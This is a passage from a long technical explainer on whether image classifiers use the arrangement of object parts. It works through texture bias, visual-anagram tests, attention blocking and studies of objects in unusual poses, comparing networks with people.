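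An invented example shows how counting parts can fail when an object appears at an unusual angle. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from parts and ignores where they are. In a side view of a bicycle, each wheel gives 4 units of evidence for "bicycle", the frame gives 2 and the saddle gives 1, for a total of 11. From directly above, each wheel is a thin dark strip with no visible circle or spokes and gives only 0.5. The frame looks like a single bar and gives 1, and the saddle still gives 1, so the total falls to 3. If a rival category, "tripod", gets 5 units in every picture, the classifier labels the bicycle correctly from the side but calls it a tripod from above.

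| Invented picture | Wheels | Frame | Saddle | Total for "bicycle" | Winner against "tripod" (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle from the side | 2 × 4 | 2 | 1 | 11 | bicycle |
| The same parts, moved around | 2 × 4 | 2 | 1 | 11 | bicycle |
| Five loose wheels | 5 × 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | bicycle |
| Bicycle from above | 2 × 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | tripod |

The classifier recognizes a dismantled bicycle because rearranging the parts doesn't change how each one looks. But an unusual camera angle changes the appearance of nearly every part, so the classifier fails to recognize an intact bicycle seen that way. In principle, this also explains how a classifier that doesn't use the arrangement of parts could fail on an overturned bus.

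The same arithmetic shows that a small shortage of familiar features is enough to make such a classifier confident in the wrong answer. If only these two categories have any real chance, the softmax turns a 2-unit lead for "tripod" into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%.

A bus on its side changes less in appearance than the bicycle seen from above, because its wheels are still round and its paint is still yellow. But its windows are at an unfamiliar angle, and if the camera shows the roof or the underside, most of the usual features are out of view.

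This explanation implies that failure on unusual poses isn't enough to show that a classifier uses a part-based strategy. A second classifier that checks whether the wheels are at either end of the frame, but finds them with the same detectors as the first, would also fail on the bicycle from above, because it wouldn't find any wheels whose positions it could check.

### Local features can be enough, but are they all that networks use?

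BagNets show that a classifier can do well on ImageNet with local features alone, but not that other classifiers use only local features. Other networks could reach the same accuracy by different methods, and the additivity test suggests that the deeper networks do differ from BagNet. Brendel and Bethge concluded only that many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part".

Brendel told Quanta Magazine in *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that deep learning was a leap, but perhaps a smaller one than some people had hoped. In the same article, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte concluded more narrowly that training on standard photographs doesn't automatically make networks combine local features into larger patterns.

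The texturising method works well with VGG networks but fails with ResNets and DenseNets. Brendel and Bethge suggested that stronger interactions between distant areas might explain this, but the failure probably isn't evidence that these networks use arrangement. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, found a simpler cause in a closely related technique, which repaints one picture in the style of another. ResNets contain shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, and these tend to produce a few very large values that dominate the sums in $G$. Removing the shortcuts from a ResNet-50 drastically improved the repainting, while adding shortcuts to a network similar to VGG made it much worse. Both effects appeared in networks with random weights, which had not learned anything about shape or arrangement.

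*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) provides better evidence. It measured how the joint effect of two image areas differs from the sum of their separate effects, with varying amounts of the rest of the picture visible. Across many networks, these interactions were strong when very little or nearly everything else was visible, and weaker in between. In a pure bag-of-features model, two distant areas would not interact in any of these conditions. However, the study scaled each network's results to compare the conditions with one another, so the results don't show how large the interactions are relative to the additive evidence.

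The size and kind of local feature also matter. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested networks on 16 broad categories. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away fine surface texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the squares. The squares are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts go through nearly every 33-pixel patch, and even BagNet-33 would lose most of its usual features. Burgert and colleagues therefore interpret the drop as reliance on small shapes, such as the outline of a part. With a more modern training recipe, the same design kept 62% of its accuracy after shuffling, so findings about ResNet-50 from 2019 may apply much less to newer models.

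None of these experiments rearranges parts while leaving every local feature intact. Doshi and colleagues came closer with pairs of pictures that use the same 16 pieces in different positions to show two different objects. The BagNets recognised both objects in at most 5.5% of pairs.

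## Experiments that rearrange an object's parts

The most direct way to test whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts is to change the arrangement while keeping the parts the same. This is hard because cutting up a picture also damages its local features. The best-known early experiment set shape against texture rather than rearranging parts.

### Elephant skin and golf balls

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. According to Doshi and colleagues' summary of the results, people classified the pictures by shape about 95% of the time, whereas standard networks such as ResNet-50 classified them by texture in 70–80% of trials. "Texture bias" soon became a popular explanation of how convolutional networks differ from people.

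In the same year, Baker, Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. A later paper by Baker and others, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarizes the main results. The networks classified a teapot with the surface of a golf ball by its texture. They did badly on glass ornaments and animal silhouettes, and they couldn't classify outline drawings at all. Baker and colleagues suspected that silhouettes were easier than glass because a silhouette's only edges are the object's boundary. If a network never separates an object from its background, nothing would lead it to give that boundary more weight than any other edge.

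The researchers then took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and scrambled the positions of the parts. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers kept the overall shape but altered the fine detail of the contour, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. Silhouettes have no surface texture, so the networks were probably using short stretches of contour, which are also local features.

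Earlier evidence had seemed more favourable to the networks. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on ordinary photographs become sensitive to small differences in shape, including the kind of property that Biederman used to tell geons apart, such as whether two edges are parallel. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the later results, because a network can detect that a window's edges are parallel without checking where the window is on the bus.

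### Flipping half a silhouette

Scattering a figure's parts may confuse people because the figure no longer looks like one object. Baker and Elder (2022) used a gentler alteration, cutting animal silhouettes across the middle, flipping the lower half, and rejoining the halves. Each figure is still connected, but a bear's front legs may now be under its rump. The researchers called these figures "Frankensteins". Elder told York University's news site, YFile, that "they have all the right local features, but in the wrong places". According to the published data, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception* (Baker, 2022), the experiment also included whole and fragmented silhouettes.

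The flip confused people but not the convolutional networks. Changes to training and design intended to make networks more like the brain didn't help, and no network accurately predicted people's judgements from trial to trial.

Doshi and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this test. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape has no effect, and a plain black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement. The labels are also a problem, because an ImageNet classifier has no category for badly assembled animals, and the correct label for a badly assembled bear is presumably still "bear". A classifier that outputs "bear" may be insensitive to the flip, or it may detect the flip and still output "bear" as the best available label.

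Elder speculated that networks would need to learn a broader range of tasks before they matched people's sensitivity to arrangement. Research on faces suggests that the task does matter. Nearly every face has two eyes above a nose above a mouth, so a network that has to tell many people apart can benefit from using the exact distances between these features. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested two networks trained to identify people. They either changed the distances between features or replaced the eyes or mouth with another person's. Both alterations changed the networks' internal descriptions of the face, but changing the distances had the larger effect. This difference must depend partly on how far the features moved, but clearly a convolutional network can learn to use arrangement when doing so helps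 with the task it is trained on.

### Two animals from the same pieces

A better test would make the correct answer depend on the arrangement. Doshi and colleagues built one from visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

They made the pictures with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text description. At each step, the generator estimated the noise twice. The first estimate, $\epsilon^{(1)}$, treated the picture as a wolf. For the second, $\epsilon^{(2)}$, the program put the pieces in their other order and treated the result as an elephant. It then moved the second estimate back into the original order (written $\Pi^{-1}$) and added the two:

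$$\epsilon = \epsilon^{(1)} + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon^{(2)}\big)$$

Removing this combined noise pushes each piece towards a form that works in both animals. All the pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, so colour and surface help little.

The test has 72 pairs of pictures and nine kinds of animal. A model's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would get both right about 1.2% of the time (1 in 81). A classifier that only added up evidence from the pieces would get the same total for both pictures in a pair, so it would give them the same label. It could label one picture in every pair correctly and still score zero.

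Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table shows some of their scores.

| Model | Training | Both animals correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | ImageNet labels | 1.4% |
| BagNet-9 | ImageNet labels | 2.8% |
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer | ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 61.1% |
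| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | images with captions | 77.8% |

The best models came close to the score of people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't explain these differences. The standard ViT-B/16 classifies 76.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly and SigLIP 75.0%, yet SigLIP recognised both animals in more than three times as many pairs. Both models are vision transformers of the same basic size and can compare distant patches, so that ability alone doesn't make a model use the patches' arrangement.

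Doshi and colleagues think the best models learned to do so because their training rewarded agreement between small areas and the whole picture. DINOv2, for instance, learned to match its output for a small crop to a second network's output for a larger one. Captions may have a similar effect, since they describe the whole scene. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in how much data they learned from, and comparing finished models can't separate the effects of training method and data.

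The way a transformer represents position also matters. In the standard ViT-B/16, each patch carries a marker for its location. Doshi and colleagues tested versions that represent the positions of patches relative to one another. One version scored 38.9%, and one that uses rotary position embedding scored 51.4%. These models also learned from labels, so a model doesn't need captions to do fairly well on the test.

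The scores are rough because the test used only 72 pairs. ResNet-50's score of 16.7% represents 12 pairs, so a few lucky answers would change it noticeably. But when the researchers repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the new scores correlated almost perfectly with the old ones (0.99).

A model might solve the anagrams without using the overall arrangement, because moving the pieces creates new features where they meet, and it might recognise the animal from those. BagNets look at small patches that can straddle the joins, so they should succeed if small features there are enough, but they got only one to four pairs right. This control covers features up to 33 pixels wide, whereas each piece is 64 pixels wide. ResNet-50's 12 correct pairs show that it is not a pure bag of features, but it could still have recognised some animals from a larger feature, such as a head that several pieces form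 together, without comparing parts across the whole animal.

### Blocking attention between patches

Patches in a standard vision transformer can exchange information only through self-attention, so researchers can test how much a model depends on this exchange by blocking it. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. In one layer at a time, they let each patch attend either only to neighbours within one or two steps or only to patches farther away. The class token, a list of numbers that summarises the image for the final decision, kept access to every patch in both conditions.

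The anagram score dropped sharply when patches could draw only on their neighbours, especially if the restriction was in a middle layer. It hardly changed when they could draw only on distant patches. The standard ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches, as expected from its lower score.

Doshi and colleagues conclude that exchange over longer distances is both necessary and sufficient for a high score, but the evidence that it is necessary is better. A patch in the middle of the picture has 12 neighbours within two steps and more than 240 patches beyond them, so blocking long-distance exchange removes far more information than blocking exchange between neighbours. Nearby patches could also still exchange information in all the other layers.

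A second experiment blocked long-distance attention in all the layers before or after a given point. In all four sizes of DINOv2, the middle layers again mattered most. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *When Models See Wholes*, add that models with high scores preserve the spatial layout of the patches into their deeper layers. This fits Fel and colleagues' finding that DINOv2 loses precise positions only towards its final layers, so they are still available in the middle layers, where the model seems to depend on them.

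Convolutional networks have no attention to block, so the same team compared them with transformers by measuring how similar a model's internal descriptions of two pictures were. ResNet-50's descriptions depended more on the pieces than on the animal. Its descriptions of a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces were more alike than those of two wolves made of different pieces, right up to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, the shared pieces mattered more in the early layers, but by the last layers they made no difference and the descriptions of the two wolves were more alike.

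### Why a higher shape bias barely moved the score

If networks rely too much on texture, an obvious remedy is to train them to rely on it less. Doshi and colleagues examined three methods that do this:

- training on pictures repainted in random styles, so that texture no longer predicts the label
- training on pictures with small pixel changes designed to cause mistakes
- keeping only the strongest activations in each layer

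All three made networks more likely to classify by shape when an image's shape and texture conflict, as in the picture of a cat with elephant skin. The anagram score rose slightly or not at all.

The reason is in how researchers calculate shape bias. Let $S$ be the number of conflict pictures that a network labels by shape and $T$ the number that it labels by texture. The usual measure is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{S}{S+T}$$

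Suppose that a network labels 20 of 100 pictures by shape, 60 by texture, and 20 as something else. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. If training then makes it so poor at recognising texture that $T$ falls to 10, its shape bias rises to 20/30, or 67%, although it recognises no more shapes than before. Doshi and colleagues used a corrected version that also takes into account the total number of pictures, $N$:

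$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{S+T}} \times \sqrt{\frac{S}{N}}$$

The correction helps but doesn't remove the problem. In the same example, the corrected score still rises from 0.22 to 0.37.

They also raised the models' shape bias without retraining them. In the original conflict pictures, the misleading texture fills the background as well as the object. Removing it from the background consistently raised shape bias, by about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

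Shape bias and the anagram score were still correlated across the 86 models (0.64). But the anagram score better predicted how well models handle noise (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias) and how much they rely on the object instead of its background on the ImageNet-9 test (0.76 against 0.32). Better training may improve all of these at once, so the correlations don't show that using the arrangement of parts makes a model more robust.

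### The dispute over texture bias

Burgert and colleagues doubt that ordinary convolutional networks have a texture bias. They have three objections to the experiments with conflict pictures. The "texture" often contained recognisable pieces of the other object, including its contours and colours. It also covered the background, giving it an advantage in any network that adds up evidence over the whole picture. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

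They also point out that when two cues conflict, a network may follow the one that is more prominent in the picture, even if it depends more on the other in ordinary photographs. Their experiment with smoothed and shuffled pictures therefore weakened only one cue at a time. Twenty people did the same task, with written category names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and models kept.

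| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 grid shuffled | 6 × 6 grid shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, conventional training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

A conventional ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The exceptions included zebras, stone walls and spiders' webs.

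No model recognised shuffled pictures better than people did, although people supposedly depend on arrangement. Recognising a shuffled picture therefore shows only that the remaining pieces were enough, not that the viewer is insensitive to arrangement. The shuffling test measures whether a viewer needs the arrangement. A viewer that doesn't need it may still be able to use it when nothing else distinguishes two pictures, which is what the anagram test measures. CLIP's high scores after shuffling are thus compatible with Doshi and colleagues' finding that models trained with captions are among the best at anagrams.

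The results have weaknesses, most of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Smoothing leaves some texture, and shuffling adds straight edges that were not in the photograph. Modern training often includes pictures with blocks missing, which may prepare a network for shuffled squares in particular. A ResNet-50 already classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so they may not be typical.

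Geirhos and colleagues thought that ResNet-50 relied on texture, and Burgert and colleagues think that it relies on small shapes. Both are local features, so the disagreement has limited bearing on whether networks use parts. Burgert and colleagues' account is closer to the everyday idea of a part, since a small shape might be the outline of an ear or a wheel. It also fits the silhouette experiments, in which the networks had no texture to use.

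CLIP was the model closest to people in this experiment. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models trained with both images and text most consistently matched people's mistakes on distorted photographs. However, these distortions, such as blur and low contrast, didn't rearrange any parts.

### Shapes in a fogged mirror

Some newer tests keep an object's shape but remove or replace its surface. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), 50 people and more than 1,000 models had to recognise objects from broken outlines. People were right half the time when only 35% of the fragments remained, while most models did poorly.

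In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) used pictures in which an unrelated scene is visible through the shape of an object, such as a guitar, as if someone had wiped that shape into a fogged mirror. They made 14,400 of these pictures from 600 photographs and tested eight image models on them with all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

| Model | Original photograph | Black shape on grey | Shape in fogged mirror |
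|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.0% | 32.2% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 76.0% | 21.3% | 0.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.7% | 31.8% | 2.0% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 92.8% | 55.4% | 6.1% |
| SigLIP2-B/16 | 91.0% | 65.1% | 23.1% |

DINOv2 and SigLIP2 again did better than models trained only on ImageNet labels. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures was worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 at recognizing even plain black shapes, which is more evidence that a higher shape bias doesn't mean better recognition of shapes.

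The low scores in the last column reflect more than a failure to use shape. Most of the drop came when the researchers added fog over a plain grey scene, before any misleading content appeared. In a matched comparison, DINOv2 fell from 54.2% to 15.0% at that step. The fog reduces contrast, which may affect the models more than the conflict between shape and scene does. The shapes also include some of the object's inner edges, so local features remain.

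In the same study, people saw 500 of the mirror pictures, chose from ten possible answers for each, and got 69.8% right. On nearly the same set, two current vision-language models, gpt-6-luna and gemini-3.8-flash, got 51.6% and 79.3%, so one of them did better than people. Most of the older models did poorly on this task. Seven of the image models got only 3.8% to 30.2% right when choosing from ten answers.

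### Which models the part-based description fits

BagNets are part-based in the sense that they add up local features and ignore how those features are arranged. This description also fits ResNet-50 fairly well. ResNet-50 solves too many anagrams to be ignoring arrangement entirely, but its internal representations depend more on the pieces than on the animal they form. The standard ViT-B/16 has a very different design but is only slightly better at anagrams, so the description fits it nearly as well.

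The description is wrong for DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, at least when two objects differ only in the arrangement of their parts. These models may still use parts, and the concepts researchers extracted from DINOv2 suggest it does. But they can also use relations between parts, which is closer to Biederman's theory than to a bag of features. For large vision-language models, the mirror pictures are indirect evidence at best, because recognising a shape through fog differs from telling apart two arrangements of the same pieces.

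These picture tests move pieces around, flip half of a silhouette, or hide a surface within a flat image, but none of them rotates an object in depth. A model can therefore do very well on anagrams and still fail to recognize a bus from below. Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026), in *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, varied both the orientation of objects and the arrangement of their parts, but they used sets of 3-D points instead of photographs.

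## Tests with familiar objects in unusual poses

Researchers usually work with 3D computer models of objects, which let them turn a bus over without changing anything else in the picture. Alcorn and colleagues, who found the pose in which Inception-v3 labelled a school bus a punching bag, bought about 100 such models and kept the 30 most realistic. Twenty were vehicles, and the other ten were objects that might appear in a street, such as a traffic light and a park bench.

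The first test used ordinary views. Each object stood upright and was turned in steps of 30° at three distances from the camera, which made 36 pictures per object. Inception-v3 classified 83.2% of them correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs. A program then placed and rotated the same objects at random. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right only 3.09% of the time. The paper's abstract describes this as misclassifying 97% of the objects' "pose space", meaning all the positions and rotations the program could choose.

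### How the search worked

The 3.09% comes from random search, which doesn't look for difficult poses. The program draws three rotation angles from the full circle and a position from anywhere in view, renders the object against plain grey, and records the model's label.

To find a pose that produces a particular wrong label, the researchers used a guided search. For each number $w_i$ that describes the pose, the program renders the object twice, once with the number slightly higher and once with it slightly lower. It then compares the loss $L$ for the wrong label it is aiming at:

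$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is 0.001. The program moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process, up to 100 times. For the median pairing of object and label, guided search reached the chosen label in 92% of attempts, and a form of random search did so in 78%. However, the researchers targeted only the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often for each object, so they already knew that these labels could be reached.

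Random search alone produced 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories as labels for the 30 objects. Most wrong answers had low confidence, with a typical probability of 0.21, compared with 0.41 for correct answers. The punching bag, at 1.0, is an extreme case. But confident mistakes occurred at nearly all distances and angles, so avoiding a few bad poses would not eliminate them.

### What the 3% figure measures

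Very few random rotations resemble an ordinary view. An object ends up within 10° of upright only if its pitch and roll are both within 10° of zero, or both within 10° of 180° (which turns it upright again, facing the other way). The chance of this is 2 × (20/360)², so a classifier that recognised all such objects and no others would score about 0.6%. Widening the limit to 30° would raise the score to about 5.6%. A score of 3% is therefore roughly what to expect from a network that recognises objects only when they are more or less upright. It sounds catastrophic mainly because most possible poses are ones a street photographer would rarely see.

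The sampled pictures were also difficult in other ways. In the ordinary views, the camera was 4, 6 or 8 units from the object, while the random positions covered 28 units of depth. An object's area in the picture shrinks with the square of its distance, so a bus four times as far away covers a sixteenth of the area. The objects identified correctly were heavily concentrated near the camera, which suggests that small size caused many of the errors. The program also ensured only that the object's centre was in the frame, so the edge could cut off much of the rest. Alcorn and colleagues don't report how accurately people identify these pictures, but people would surely have got some of them wrong too.

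Still, size and framing probably don't explain most of the failures. When the researchers kept 15 vehicles centred at a fixed distance and changed only pitch and roll, Inception-v3 misclassified all 15 in 83% of the sampled poses. The model was also far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side but can be just as small or as close to the edge of the picture as a bus.

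The study is also known for finding that rotating an object by 8 to 10 degrees can make Inception-v3 misclassify it. For each object, the researchers took 100 random poses that the network had classified correctly. They changed one pose parameter at a time, trying 100 new values for each, and recorded how often the network failed and the smallest change that made it fail.

| What changed | Failure rate | Smallest change that caused an error |
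|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

These are medians over poses and then over objects. The starting poses came from random search, so many were already unusual, and the last column gives the most damaging small change out of 100 attempts. The figures therefore don't mean that tilting an upright bus by 8° usually makes the network fail. A shift of two pixels could also cause an error, which suggests that many of the starting poses were near the limit of what Inception-v3 could recognise.

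Failure rates were lower for yaw than for pitch or roll, as one would expect if the training photographs show vehicles from all sides but nearly always on their wheels.

### Transfer to other networks

Alcorn and colleagues next took 1,350 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. These rates are almost no evidence that the networks share a specific weakness, because a network that fails on nearly every random pose will also fail on nearly every pose that another network misclassified. In the same study, AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses.

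ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of cases, and AlexNet did so in 10.1%. Unrelated guesses among 1,000 categories would agree far less often. The networks seem to share some mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same photographs.

YOLOv3 provides a better test of transfer. It is an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it, and it was trained on a different set of photographs. Alcorn and colleagues tested it on 13 of the objects. It was right on 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently recognised, but on only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified, so many of the same poses are difficult for both programs. Results on the difficult poses varied widely between objects. YOLOv3 recognised the umbrella in 67% of them and the school bus in 0.3%, or 4 out of 1,350.

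The researchers also collected 150 real photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and recreated them with their computer models. Inception-v3 also misclassified 98.3% of the recreations of photographs that looked unlike those in ImageNet. So the failures are not an artefact of computer graphics. But the test can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose photographs that the network had misclassified.

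### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues measured how often classifiers fail on real photographs in *ObjectNet* (2019). The photographs show household objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so a classifier can't rely on chairs usually being upright and in a dining room. The objects are mostly in the centre of the picture with nothing in front of them, which should make ObjectNet easier than ImageNet. Even so, accuracy was 40–45% lower than on other test sets.

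TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes the researchers as saying that performance varied by 15% depending on the background, 20% on the object's rotation, and 15% on the camera's viewpoint. These figures add up to more than the total drop, so they can't be separate shares of it. They suggest that pose mattered at least as much as background, and that the pose failures found with computer models also occur with ordinary objects in people's homes.

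Later scores on ObjectNet are hard to compare with these because, as *Perception Encoder* (2025) points out, researchers normally measure robustness on a subset of the original 313 kinds of object. Scores on this subset also don't separate the effects of pose and background, so a model could improve by depending less on familiar rooms while still having trouble with overturned chairs.

### Thirty-eight networks

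Abbas and Deny (2023), in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, ran a simpler version of Alcorn and colleagues' experiment on 38 newer networks. They used 17 objects that an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when they were nearly upright. They kept each object at a fixed size, rotated it about one axis at a time, and showed it on two natural backgrounds and on plain grey, making 27,540 pictures in total.

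Every network did worse on the rotated objects than on the same objects within 10° of upright. The drops ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, with an average of 29.5. These are serious failures, but the drops are much smaller than a fall from 83% to 3%.

The best network was a version of EfficientNet trained with a method called Noisy Student, which used 300 million photographs. The amount of data alone doesn't explain its success, because SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs, did no better. A smaller EfficientNet trained the same way on the same photographs did only about as well as networks trained on much less data. Abbas and Deny also note that Noisy Student training includes rotated and sheared copies of pictures, while SWAG's uses only cropping and flipping. These copies helped most when the whole picture was rotated and less when the object turned in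 depth, since rotating a flat photograph can't reveal a side it doesn't show, such as the underside of a car.

All the networks were worst at about 90° and improved as the rotation approached 180°. This bears on the two explanations of the overturned bus from the study of InceptionV1's car detector. If a network failed because it checks whether the wheels are below the windows, an upside-down bus should be the hardest, since that relation is reversed. A bus on its side should be the hardest if the network failed because its detectors respond only to windows and other features at familiar angles, since a horizontal edge is vertical after a quarter turn but horizontal again after a half turn.

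The low point at 90° fits the second explanation, which doesn't involve arrangement, better than the first. This evidence is only suggestive, because turning an object by 90° in depth also hides its usual features and brings its top, underside or end into view. But Abbas and Deny found the same low point when they rotated objects within the plane of the picture, which brings nothing new into view.

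The background also affected the best and worst networks differently. The weaker ones did better when the background stayed upright while the object turned, apparently because the upright scenery still helped them. The best ones did better when the background turned with the object, and they improved when the researchers removed the natural background. Abbas and Deny think the mismatch between an upright scene and an overturned object made the object harder for the best networks to recognize.

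Combining several changes made the results much worse. Rotating objects about all three axes instead of one cost a further 6 to 16.5 points, and changing the size as well brought the total drop to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple formula predicted the combined accuracy well:

$$P(\text{correct when rotated and resized}) \approx P(\text{correct when rotated}) \times P(\text{correct when resized})$$

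A network that is right 60% of the time on rotated objects and 50% of the time on resized ones would be right about 30% of the time on objects that are both rotated and resized. This helps explain why Alcorn and colleagues measured such low accuracy. Their random poses combined rotation about three axes with changes in distance and position, and each change reduced the accuracy that remained after the others.

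Networks had less trouble with real objects. Abbas and Deny also tested them on about 10,000 frames from videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on a standard set of photographs of the same kinds of objects, and four networks trained on very large collections did almost equally well on both. The people filming probably didn't turn many of the objects over, so the videos contain unfamiliar angles but few very strange ones. This test is probably more relevant than the artificial one to a classifier that someone points at a kettle on a worktop, but less relevant to a car that has to recognise a wrecked lorry.

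### People and networks on the same pictures

None of these studies measured how well people do. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested 24 people on the same pictures as the networks. For each of 51 kinds of object, from lawn mowers to parachutes, they made 180 pictures of a computer model in random rotations, with no background. They then used the Noisy Student EfficientNet to choose an upright picture of each object, a rotated one that the network recognised, and a rotated one that it misclassified. EfficientNet recognised all 180 rotations of six objects, so those six had no misclassified picture. This left 147 pictures, 96 of them rotated.

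Each picture came with two possible answers. One was correct, and the other was usually EfficientNet's wrong answer, or its second choice if its first choice was correct. People chose between them by pressing a key. For the vision networks, the researchers compared the scores for the two categories and ignored the other 998. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Everyone first answered the questions after seeing each picture briefly, then answered them again with no time limit. In the first round, half the participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. Half a second of flickering coloured squares immediately followed each picture. This pattern, called a mask, is meant to stop the brain from processing the picture further.

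| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 Vision | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
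| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People with no time limit found the rotated objects no harder than the upright ones. The five vision networks, which included SWAG and a vision transformer, were almost perfect on upright objects and lost about a third of their accuracy on rotated ones. Because guessing gives 50%, the drop in accuracy understates the drop in recognition. If a viewer recognises a share $r$ of the objects and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $r + (1-r)/2$. By this rough calculation, the networks recognised about 34% of the rotated objects, while people recognised 40% in 40 milliseconds, 77% in 150 milliseconds and 98% with no time limit.

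Ollikka and colleagues also turned the objects by up to 10° from upright, and the five networks classified between 91.1% and 100% of these pictures correctly. The use of computer-generated pictures therefore does not explain the networks' failures on unusual poses. The result also suggests that a turn as small as Alcorn and colleagues' "8 degrees" does not usually cause an error.

The models that work with language varied far more than the vision networks. Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about one picture of the people's score. This shows that a system available in 2024 could handle unusual poses, at least with two answers to choose from, and that the weakness isn't common to all neural networks. But the test gives no clue as to what Google did differently. Learning from text as well as pictures can't be sufficient, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than the vision networks. (Claude 3 Opus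 scored below chance, which is possible because the researchers counted any reply other than the two options as wrong.)

SigLIP models were among the best at visual anagrams, where only the arrangement of the pieces distinguishes two animals. On unusual poses, SigLIP also did much better than SWAG, the best of the five vision networks, which scored 70.1%. This is what we would expect if using arrangement helped with unusual poses, but SigLIP is only one model, and its training on captions could have improved both abilities separately.

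### The bias in the choice of pictures

Almost half the rotated pictures were chosen because a neural network had failed on them. Other networks will probably fail on them too, so the overall figure of 67.1% makes networks look worse than they would on randomly chosen poses. The wrong answer choices also favour people, because many are answers EfficientNet had already given by mistake.

Ollikka and colleagues therefore reported the two groups separately. On the poses that EfficientNet had recognised, the vision networks averaged 80.0% and people were close to 100%. On the poses that it had misclassified, people did about equally well, but the networks fell to 54.2%, barely better than guessing. So people have a clear advantage even on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised, a selection that, if anything, favours the networks.

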